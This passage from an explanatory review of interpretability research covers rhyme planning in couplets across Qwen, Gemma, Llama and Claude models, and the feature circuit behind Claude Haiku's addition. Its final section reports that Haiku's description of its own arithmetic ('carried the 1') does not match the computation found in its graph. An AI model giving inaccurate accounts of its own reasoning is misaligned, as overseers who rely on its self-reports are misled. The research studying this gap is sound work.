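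It is less clear whether the words in between prepare for the new rhyme. They do change, since at 8B and 14B the steered lines departed from the originals sooner than lines that differed only because of random sampling. To test whether the changes help, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the model finish each one while they steered it towards the new sound. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the changed wording apparently gave it no advantage.

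A companion test gave weak evidence of backward planning. Without steering, the models finished the rewritten lines with the old rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and the original lines nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the new wording may suit the old rhyme less well. However, the researchers had selected couplets that the models already rhymed correctly, which inflates the figure for the original lines. They conclude that Qwen-3 shows no strong backward planning in couplets.

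They did find what may be the beginnings of such planning. Some of the 14B model's graphs contain a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that is active before the model writes "in the". When they activated features like this in the middle of simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the phrase to fit.

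### A different test of the words in between

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They report both forward and backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1B to 32B, including Qwen-3 models. They used no transcoders. Instead they changed the rhyme with a steering vector, the difference between a model's average activity on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another:

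$$\mathbf{s} = m\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{2} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{1})$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{1}$ is the average activity, at one layer and one token, over 85 opening lines with the original rhyme, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{2}$ is the same average for the desired rhyme. The researchers set the multiplier $m$ to 1.5, added the vector at a single token of a new opening line, and let the model write the rest. They tested 20 pairs drawn from ten rhyming sounds. When they added the vector at the last word of the first line, the method worked in every model. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one.

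Maar and colleagues tested whether the wording of a line prepares for its rhyme. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. Suppose a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the wording leads up to "trick", the model should tend to choose a word with the same sound even when "brick" is missing. All the models produced the right sound more often than chance. With lines written under steering, they produced the new sound about as often as they produced the original sound with ordinary lines. In one example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

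This may be a more sensitive test than the one Hanna and Ameisen used. They left the steering on while they compared the two lines, and its effect on the rhyme could mask a modest effect of the wording. With the first line gone and the steering off, only the wording can make the rhyme more likely. But it could do so because of the couplet's subject. A couplet that opens with "night" will probably be about darkness and light, and will tend to end in "bright" whether or not the model planned it. This explanation seems less likely for sounds such as "-ip" or "-it", which the test also included. The result is good evidence that these models write lines that lead up to their rhymes, but weaker evidence that they do so because of a plan.

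The two teams agree more on when the rhyme influences the second line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that carry the rhyme into that line. In four examples, replacing only these heads' output in an unsteered model with their output from a steered one reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mostly affect word choice near the end of the second line. The change is typically a short phrase, such as "sun and rain" in place of "every trick".

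That fits the features in Qwen that become active near the end of the line. It also narrows the difference between Qwen and Haiku, because the clearest evidence of backward planning in Haiku is the word "like", only three words before "rabbit".

### The last word or the newline?

If changing the representation of the first line's last word changes the rhyme, that isn't strong evidence that the model plans in advance. The word is part of the prompt, so altering its representation is similar to giving the model a different first line. A model that ignored the rhyme until it had to produce the rhyming word would still use the altered sound. The newline has no sound of its own, so the model must have put any information about the rhyme there.

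Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much the same with a different method, activation patching, which replaces a model's activity at one token with its activity from another run. They used pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "filled with silent doom" and "filled with silent dread". If patching activity from the "dread" prompt into the "doom" prompt makes the model rhyme with "dread", that activity carries information about the rhyme. After one successful patch, the model wrote "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed".

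The study tested 14 models, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each pair. The table gives the share of lines that used the new rhyme when every layer was patched at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
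| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other seven models exceeded a 7 per cent success rate at the newline, but Gemma 3 27B reached 63 per cent. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word controls the rhyme in Gemma's early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word's influence drops and the newline controls the rhyme instead, with success peaking at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

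They traced it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the model with only the last word changed, recorded what these heads wrote to the newline, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, about nine-tenths of the 63 per cent peak from patching the whole newline. Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for the peak runs from 48 to 78 per cent. Still, that is far from the results for the other models, and a repeat with steering vectors gave the same pattern.

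Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend on the newline alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the newline or the last word of the first line, the model could still rhyme using the other. It failed only when they blocked both. Haiku may also have a second copy of the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, which the position test with the "green" feature wouldn't reveal.

### When a rhyme is readable but unused

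Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, using a model's activity on the newline, on average eight tokens earlier. They trained each probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200.

Many models appeared to plan in the probe results. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the newline did far better than one on the next token. In the Gemma 3 family, this advantage grew with model size, from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. But in ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

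A probe can read the rhyme from the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, but the newline has almost no influence on what those models write. When Ma and Rui replaced it, the rhyme changed in 1 or 2 per cent of lines. Attention probably copies information about the last word before the newline to the newline routinely, since the two are adjacent. The researchers train the probe to find that information, but the model's later layers don't necessarily use it. These models seem to get the rhyme from the last word itself.

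A patch can fail even where the rhyme is stored, because a model might keep two copies and use the unchanged one. In these two models, however, changing the last word changes the rhyme in about three-quarters of cases, even when the newline is left unchanged. If the copy on the newline mattered much, it should have prevented many of these changes.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in prose. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the models' activity at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the new animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually didn't change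 the animal at all. There was also no sign that the models chose earlier words to prepare for the animal. For example, one model wrote "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

### In the smallest models, steering changes the first word

Jacopin tried to repeat Haiku's position test as closely as open tools allow. He used four models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters and six open cross-layer transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Of the three claims he had separated, he reproduced only the claim that the intervention works at a single position. In six combinations that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier, so it was never the newline.

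The single position is also weak evidence, because random features that Jacopin injected had their greatest effect at the last token too, where they could boost the words most associated with them. Any intervention acts most strongly right before the output. The real rhyme features stood out only by the size of their effect, which was large enough to change the text much in just two combinations. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B.

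Jacopin (2026) had earlier described the same pattern as a replication of the Haiku result in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* He argued that small models commit to an answer in their early layers, that particular attention heads carry it to the output, and that no later layer reverses it. In a July 2026 correction, he wrote that what he had called the planning site was the last token of the prompt, and that the newline had no effect in these models. The commitment he found therefore occurs in early layers, not early in the line of verse.

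The original version also claimed that only cross-layer transcoders could reveal planning, because six other methods, including steering vectors and patching, had failed to change the rhymes of Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin now limits that claim to the methods as he tested them. Maar and colleagues had steered rhymes in models as small as 1B parameters without a transcoder.

A prompt that stops right before the rhyming word leaves a model nothing to plan, so for the later paper Jacopin also ran a fairer test. He ended the prompt at the newline after the third line of a four-line poem, intervened there, and had the model write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines across four combinations and four conditions. The intervention had an immediate effect that then faded. When he suppressed the natural rhyme and injected "around" in Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", but the rhyme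 about six words later did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the previous line.

No way of counting showed a convincing change of rhyme in this experiment. With steering, the number of lines that ended in the sound of "around" rose from 21 in 720 to 38, but that count includes any line that starts with "around" and repeats it at the end. Jacopin then did a recount he hadn't planned in advance, leaving out every line that contained the injected word, and the number fell from 17 without steering to zero with it.

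He also patched the newline directly, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Replacing all of the newline's activity at every layer of Gemma 2 2B moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a true rate of about 1.4 per cent. The newline's activity did differ between the two poems, so it carried some trace of the last word, but the model didn't use that trace for the rhyme.

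### How much depends on the settings

Jacopin's experiments also give reason for caution about steering in general, because the results depended heavily on the strength, feature and transcoder used. He had no published strength to copy, so he tried eight. The best one ranged from 1 in one combination to 25 in others, and one small Qwen model responded less and less as the strength rose. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one combination, the feature that best matched the rhyming sound made the target word 3.5 times as likely, while one that best matched the word itself made it 33,860 times as likely. Across all seven combinations, the largest increase varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and it depended more on the transcoder than on the model.

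The ratios are huge partly because the starting probabilities are tiny. After the 33,860-fold increase, the target word still had a probability of only 0.009, so the model would almost never have written it. Jacopin recommends reporting the starting and final probabilities, along with what the model writes.

This makes the exact size of any steering effect in Haiku hard to interpret, and a different feature or strength might have given a different curve. But it less easily explains away the main result. In Jacopin's controls, an intervention with no special connection to a plan works best right before the output, whereas steering the "green" feature in Haiku had no effect there but worked a whole line earlier. Injected words also ended most of the lines Haiku wrote in the 25-poem test, so the effect was more than a slight increase in a tiny probability.

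Jacopin's steering is also limited by how he selected features. He had no tool for drawing attribution graphs with these transcoders, so he chose features by the words they promote. This favours features that promote the next word and could miss those that represent a word planned for later. The features he suppressed weren't active at the position where his intervention worked, so suppressing them added an artificial push away from the old rhyme rather than removing a plan. His patching experiment avoids these problems because it doesn't use features, but it covers only one small model.

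### The carrot couplet in a newer Claude model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) reexamines the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer Anthropic model. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a vector of internal activity in ordinary English and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description. The description for the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentions a rabbit. These descriptions can contain invented details, and a carrot might suggest a rabbit to any reader, so the researchers tested whether the representation affects the rhyme.

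They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity on the newline. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the ends of the lines, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering only succeeded about half the time, and it sometimes produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the newline's vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

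Anthropic's announcement of this work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, states without qualification that Opus 4.6 plans to end on "rabbit". The steering results suggest that something on the newline influences the ending, but they don't show a clean plan that researchers can swap for another. Opus 4.6 may also have seen the answer in training. Lindsey and colleagues published the couplet in March 2025, and the unsteered line that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print for Opus 4.6 matches Haiku's word for word. A remembered "rabbit" could still guide the line, but it wouldn't show that the model picks its own rhymes in advance.

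Another result in the same paper supports the original finding. The outright replacement that failed on Opus 4.6 consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5 when the researchers applied it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This experiment uses no transcoder or hand-picked features, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the original experiment. However, both come from the same company, and several people worked on both.

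### Why the models differ

Whether a model plans its rhyme at the newline depends on its design or training as well as its size. Larger models rhyme better, and within the Gemma 3 family the newline begins to affect the rhyme only at 27B. But newline steering also works in the smaller Gemma 2 9B, and newline interventions fail in the larger Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B.

Poor transcoders could explain some failures to find a plan, particularly in Jacopin's steering experiments, but not the failures of patching, which needs no transcoder. Differences in how models divide text into tokens don't seem to be enough to explain the results either. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, which gives it an extra place to store information. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate, and they don't use the newline for the rhyme.

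The evidence fits better with different models keeping the rhyme in different places. Qwen and Llama leave it on the last word of the first line and retrieve it from there. Haiku and two of the Gemma models also move it to the newline. The smallest models may improvise, though Jacopin calls this an inference from not finding a plan. The larger ones probably don't fit a strict division between planning and improvising. A model can begin a line before a particular ending is planned, retrieve the sound near the end, and still choose the last few words to lead up to the rhyme.

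Even Gemma 3 27B may not plan exactly as Haiku does. In Haiku, the newline holds candidate words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Ma and Rui counted a patch as successful if the line ended in any word with the new sound, so their results show that the newline carries the rhyme sound in Gemma, but not whether Gemma has already selected the word.

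## How does the model add 36 and 59?

Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with the single token "95", so it has to work out both digits in one pass through its layers. The school method of addition is awkward here because it goes from right to left. It adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, and only then reaches the first digit of the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku estimates the size of the sum and works out its exact last digit in parallel, then combines the two. It has memorised a table of one-digit sums, like the one many people know by heart. This is much smaller than a table of all 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, which Haiku might have memorised instead.

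### Reading an operand plot

To see what each feature does in addition, the researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded the feature's activity on the equals sign. An operand plot displays the results as a square grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier plotted single neurons of open models in this way. The shape of the pattern reveals what the feature responds to:

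| Pattern in the plot | What the feature tracks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical line | One of the two numbers | One number is 59 |
| Diagonal line | The total | The sum is 95 |
| Isolated point | A particular pair | 36 with 59 |
| Pattern repeating every ten | Last digits | The sum ends in 5 |
| Smeared line or point | Approximate values | The sum is near 92 |

Sums of 95 form a diagonal on the plot because 35+60, 36+59 and 37+58 lie next to each other. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" therefore appears as parallel diagonal stripes ten apart, and a feature for sums near 92 appears as a broad diagonal band. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 appears as a regular grid of points. The plot shows whether the feature is active on every one of these 10,000 prompts, so the labels are better supported than labels based on a sample of passages.

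### From the two numbers to 95

The graph starts with features on the two numbers. Some represent the exact number, some its last digit and some its rough size. Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens.

One path estimates the approximate size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. Each of these labels gives the approximate middle of a range, so 59 can count as both "near 57" and "near 60". A separate path deals only with last digits. The 9 of 59 activates a feature for adding something that ends in 9. Together with the 6 of 36, this activates a feature for the pair 6 and 9, and then one for a sum that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of moderate precision, which helps narrow down the size of the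 sum.

The paths together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and Haiku outputs "95". The earlier features also affect the output directly. The rough-size features raise the scores of all numbers in their range, and the feature for 6 and 9 raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, so only 95 gets a boost from both.

The feature for 6 and 9 is a lookup-table feature, because it responds to a pair of properties and promotes the matching property of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the circuit needs this intermediate step. Because a feature's inputs simply add up, one that receives information about each number separately has a total input of

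$$f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + c$$

where $g(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $h(b)$ is that of the second, and $c$ is a constant that includes the threshold. The feature is active when $f$ is above zero. Now suppose that a single feature is to recognise every pair that adds up to 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. Whatever $g$ and $h$ are, it follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which do not make 5. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in one step from the separate numbers. Lookup features get around this by recognising particular pairs, and a later feature can then collect all the pairs that give the same result.

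Ameisen and colleagues apply the same argument to Haiku's neurons. But the argument would apply to the transcoder's features even if Haiku combined the numbers in some other way, so lookup features in the graph don't prove that Haiku itself uses a lookup table. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this example to show how finely transcoder features can divide up a computation.

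### How accurate must the estimate be?

A last digit of 5 leaves ten candidates below 100 (5, 15, 25, ..., 95). Since they are ten apart, any estimate less than 5 away from 95 picks out the right one. For example, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. If the rough path gives a range instead of a single estimate, the range can be ten numbers wide, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

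None of the feature groups in the simplified graph represents carrying a 1, although Haiku describes doing so when asked for its method. Instead, the carry is accounted for by how precise the rough path's estimate is. If that path used only the tens digits, it could place the sum only between 80 and 98, a range that includes both 85 and 95. The last digits add up to 5 in the first case and 15 in the second, so choosing between them means deciding whether to carry a 1. To choose correctly, the rough path needs to register that 36 is past the middle of the thirties and that 59 is nearly 60. Features centred on values such as 36 and 57 can supply this information. If each number is off by no more than 2, the sum is off by no more than 4, which is close enough to tell 95 from 85.

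The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also implicitly contains the carry, since those digits add up to 15. But the next feature on its path represents only that the sum ends in 5, and the digits 2 and 3 would activate it just as well.

### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its normal value. When they did this to the features for a last digit of 6, activity fell along the whole units path, from the lookup feature to "the sum ends in 95", while "the sum is near 92" stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. When they did the same to the features for a last digit of 9, it answered 91.

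Both wrong answers are in the nineties, so Haiku lost the correct last digit but kept the approximate size, as it should if separate paths supply them. This is more informative than the exact digits, which Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into. The 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to itself in the last place, but by the same logic, losing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6.

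Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers reduced activity along the rough path and left the units path unaffected. Some of this separation between the paths results from how the researchers compute the graph, so it is weaker evidence than the model's answers.

Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers. This suggests that the rest of the circuit locates the sum well within the ten-number limit, at least on this prompt. Suppressing "the sum ends in 95" spread the answers more widely, perhaps because only the "near 92" features still constrained them.

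The same arrangement appears for other sums too. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the direct connections among all the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections make sense given the operand plots, and they follow the same order, from features for one number to lookup features to features for the sum. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

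### The same feature in other kinds of text

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for passages that activate the lookup feature for 6 and 9. Many of these passages contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is most active where Haiku has to predict the end minute of an observation that started at minute 6. The answer is 45, which is 6 plus 39.

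Another passage is a table of business figures in which the monthly cost rises from $26,880 to $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues give the increase as $8,970, although the two costs differ by $8,940. Either way, adding roughly 9 thousand to 26 thousand gives the 35 at the start of the next cost.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations, such as one that begins "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", giving the journal, volume, page and first digit of the year. *Polymer* first appeared in 1960, so if it publishes one volume a year, volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). Haiku completes the year with "995". The graph contains five features from the plain sum, including this lookup feature and the one for numbers near 36 and 60. They take their input from features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0, rather than from a second number in the prompt.

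Lindsey and colleagues then changed the lookup feature and recorded the most likely years:

| Change | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1995 (98.6%) | 1994 (0.4%) | Several at 0.1% |
| Suppress "6 and 9" at −2× | 1997 (54.8%) | 1993 (22.2%) | 1998 (8.5%) |
| Suppress "6 and 9" at −1×, insert "9 and 9" | 1998 (66.6%) | 1995 (18.2%) | 1997 (7.2%) |

1998 is the year we would expect from the swap, because two numbers ending in 9 have a sum ending in 8. Haiku cannot have learned this date for volume 36 from correct citations, which would all give 1995. The researchers needed only the ordinary strength of the new feature, whereas the Texas swaps needed at least double the strength. The result partly answers the doubt about whether lookup features belong only to the transcoder. Haiku's later layers evidently use the information in this direction as the last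 digit of a sum, even if Haiku did not use a table to produce it.

The suppression result is less specific. The six most likely years all lie between 1992 and 1999, so Haiku kept the decade but no longer determined the final digit. However, it strongly preferred 1997 and 1993 to the years around them, and nothing in the circuit explains why.

The graphs also leave out an earlier step. In each of these texts, Haiku has to find the right numbers and recognise that it should add them before the addition circuit can do so. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain how it does this for a citation or a table.

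### When the sum is only a step

In a longer calculation, the result of an addition may be only an intermediate step. To complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" correctly with 27, Haiku has to use the 9 from 4 + 5 without outputting it, even though a lookup feature for 4 plus 5 normally promotes "9" as the output.

In the graph for this prompt, the lookup feature for 4 plus 5 still promotes the answer "9". But a group of features for expressions that multiply a sum is also active. This group strengthens the lookup features for 4 plus 5 and for 3 times 9, as well as a feature that represents 9 as an intermediate result. The 3 times 9 feature then promotes "27", and features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9 also contribute.

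The intermediate-step feature lowers the score of "9" more than any other token's, so it may keep Haiku from giving the partial result as its answer. But its influence in this graph is weak, and the strongest negative inputs to "9" come from error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku relies on this feature to avoid answering "9". They support this account with a graph but no interventions, so it is more tentative than their account of 36+59.

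### Rules, waves and clocks

Other researchers have studied addition in open models, whose neurons they can examine directly, and they describe it in very different terms. Nikankin and colleagues analysed arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others are active when a number is even.

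Several rules apply to any one problem, and each raises the score of the right answer a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they consider neither an algorithm nor memorisation of whole answers. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The other rules still supported the right answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but on average they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

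*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes numbers in terms of waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same height at 5, 15 and 25, so it carries information about the last digit. One that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even. A wave that repeats only after hundreds of numbers changes slowly, so it gives only a number's rough size.

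They trained GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Filtering the long waves out of its MLP outputs cut accuracy to 36 per cent, and its answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Filtering the short waves out of its attention outputs cut accuracy to 78 per cent, with errors smaller than 6. Damage to Haiku's rough path and units path should produce these two kinds of error, respectively.

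Zhou and colleagues also found that whenever GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a mistake in addition, the error was a multiple of ten. This is consistent with the models getting the last digit right but estimating the sum poorly. But it doesn't identify the mechanism, since a person who forgets to carry also gets an answer exactly 10 too low.

In the third account, published shortly before the Haiku papers, the waves become positions on dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that a model's representation of a number $a$ is close to a combination of

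$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the first entry adds a straight line. A line and a single circle together trace out a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

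Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on a dial. On the dial for period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the dial for period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

To distinguish 95 from 94 and 96 using the second dial alone, the model would have to read it to within 1.8 degrees. If the first dial supplies the last digit, the second only has to be read to within 5 units, or 18 degrees. The first dial also has to be read to within 18 degrees, which is half a unit on that dial. Two rough readings can therefore replace one that is ten times as precise, which would explain why training leads the model to compute size and last digit separately.

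Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers tested the first part by giving the model a wrong first number and then patching in a representation of the right one. Patching in the model's own representation raised the score of the right answer by as much as 8.34. The fitted helix, which has only nine components, raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial fit managed 3.09. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect it relies on a trigonometric identity, such as

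$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

### Do these accounts conflict?

The three accounts largely describe the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron that is active for even numbers fits both one of Nikankin's rules and a wave of period 2 with a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues report that some important Haiku features have operand plots much like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. Ameisen and colleagues also see a high-precision and a low-precision version of the Clock method in Haiku. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) likewise treats waves and neuron-level rules as possible ways of producing the same geometry.

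The lookup features may also perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The identity for $\cos(a+b)$ multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. A unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do that in one step, for the same reason that it cannot recognise a sum, but a set of features for particular pairs of digits could. This way of fitting the accounts together is a conjecture that nobody has tested on Haiku.

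*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rules and waves can be one mechanism. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons, that take part in addition. The neurons form separate groups, each computing the sum for a wave of a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron's pattern of activity across problems matches the wave it contributes to.

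Llama reuses these neurons for other kinds of question, as Haiku does with its lookup feature. Asked which month is six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted round that. When the researchers patched the internal result of this question into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to answer 14, or occasionally 114, and never a month. Even for month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, 63 per cent of the patches produced the correct sum, so the error was often in the conversion.

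Studies disagree about which layers compute each part of the sum. Zhou and colleagues attribute the last digit mainly to attention layers and the rough size to MLPs in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J and Llama, MLPs compute both, and Haiku's lookup features also represent MLP computation. GPT-2 XL may work differently from these models, especially after training on only addition problems.

Haiku also has number features that a small set of waves can't describe well. Some are for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and one promotes "simple" numbers such as multiples of 100 and 360. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the waves as part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together. They also found the helix for the sum less influential in Llama than in the other two models.

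Models that represent numbers in the same way may also add them differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave-like number representations across many kinds of language models. But it also finds that in models trained from scratch on sums that fit in a single token, the representations varied unpredictably with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. Findings about the waves in Llama are therefore only indirect evidence about Haiku.

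### Larger numbers and carrying

Estimating a sum to within 5 takes only modest precision when the sum is below 200, but near 900 the error must stay within about half a per cent. In the models examined in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), representations of numbers get closer together as the numbers grow, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. This scale explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between representations, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the number of digits. An estimate based on such a scale would be less accurate for larger sums. Even below 100, all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested had more trouble with larger numbers.

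One solution is to treat the tens as a separate digit too. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that several open models do this with three-digit numbers, even when the model reads each number as one token. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the units, tens or hundreds, then replaced the activity of one group with its activity from another sum. For example, replacing the units group's activity in 347+231=578 with its activity from 261+512=773 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, these replacements changed only the intended digit in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were about half as high.

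Together the groups include about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a typical layer, so intervening on them is much less precise than suppressing one lookup feature. Still, a model that represented only a number's rough size and last digit would have no separate tens digit to change. Haiku might do something similar with longer numbers, since it has features for leading digits, but Ameisen and colleagues mapped its circuit only for numbers below 100, where rough size and tens digit are hard to tell apart.

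Baeumel and colleagues excluded sums with carries from their main experiments so that each digit of the answer would depend on only one pair of digits. They concluded from a supplementary experiment that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. In Haiku's sum, however, the estimate has to be precise because of the carry, so the main results don't cover the hardest part of the problem.

Some models do represent a carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) follows multi-digit addition through the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and finds a stage where information about carrying emerges. The clearest case is a much smaller model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), trained only on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model uses each space to store the number it has to carry into the digit that follows. The paper suggests that large general models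 lack such a procedure because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

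## Does the model describe its own arithmetic correctly?

Haiku mostly misdescribed its arithmetic in the one case that Lindsey and colleagues examined. They asked it to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, 3+5+1, to get 9.

This is the method most schools teach, and it gives the right answer, but Haiku seems to have used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as in the graph for the sum on its own. So Haiku doesn't switch to the school method when the sum comes up in conversation.

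| Step in Haiku's explanation | Nearest match in the graph |
|---|---|
| Add the ones: 6+9=15 | A lookup feature for 6 and 9, leading to "the sum ends in 5" |
| Carry the 1 | None |
| Add the tens: 3+5+1=9 | A path that estimates the whole sum as near 92 |
| Result: 95 | A feature for sums ending in 95, combined with the estimate |

The first step is the most accurate. Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9 separately from the rest of the sum, but the match isn't exact, because the lookup feature leads to a feature for sums that end in 5 rather than to the number 15.

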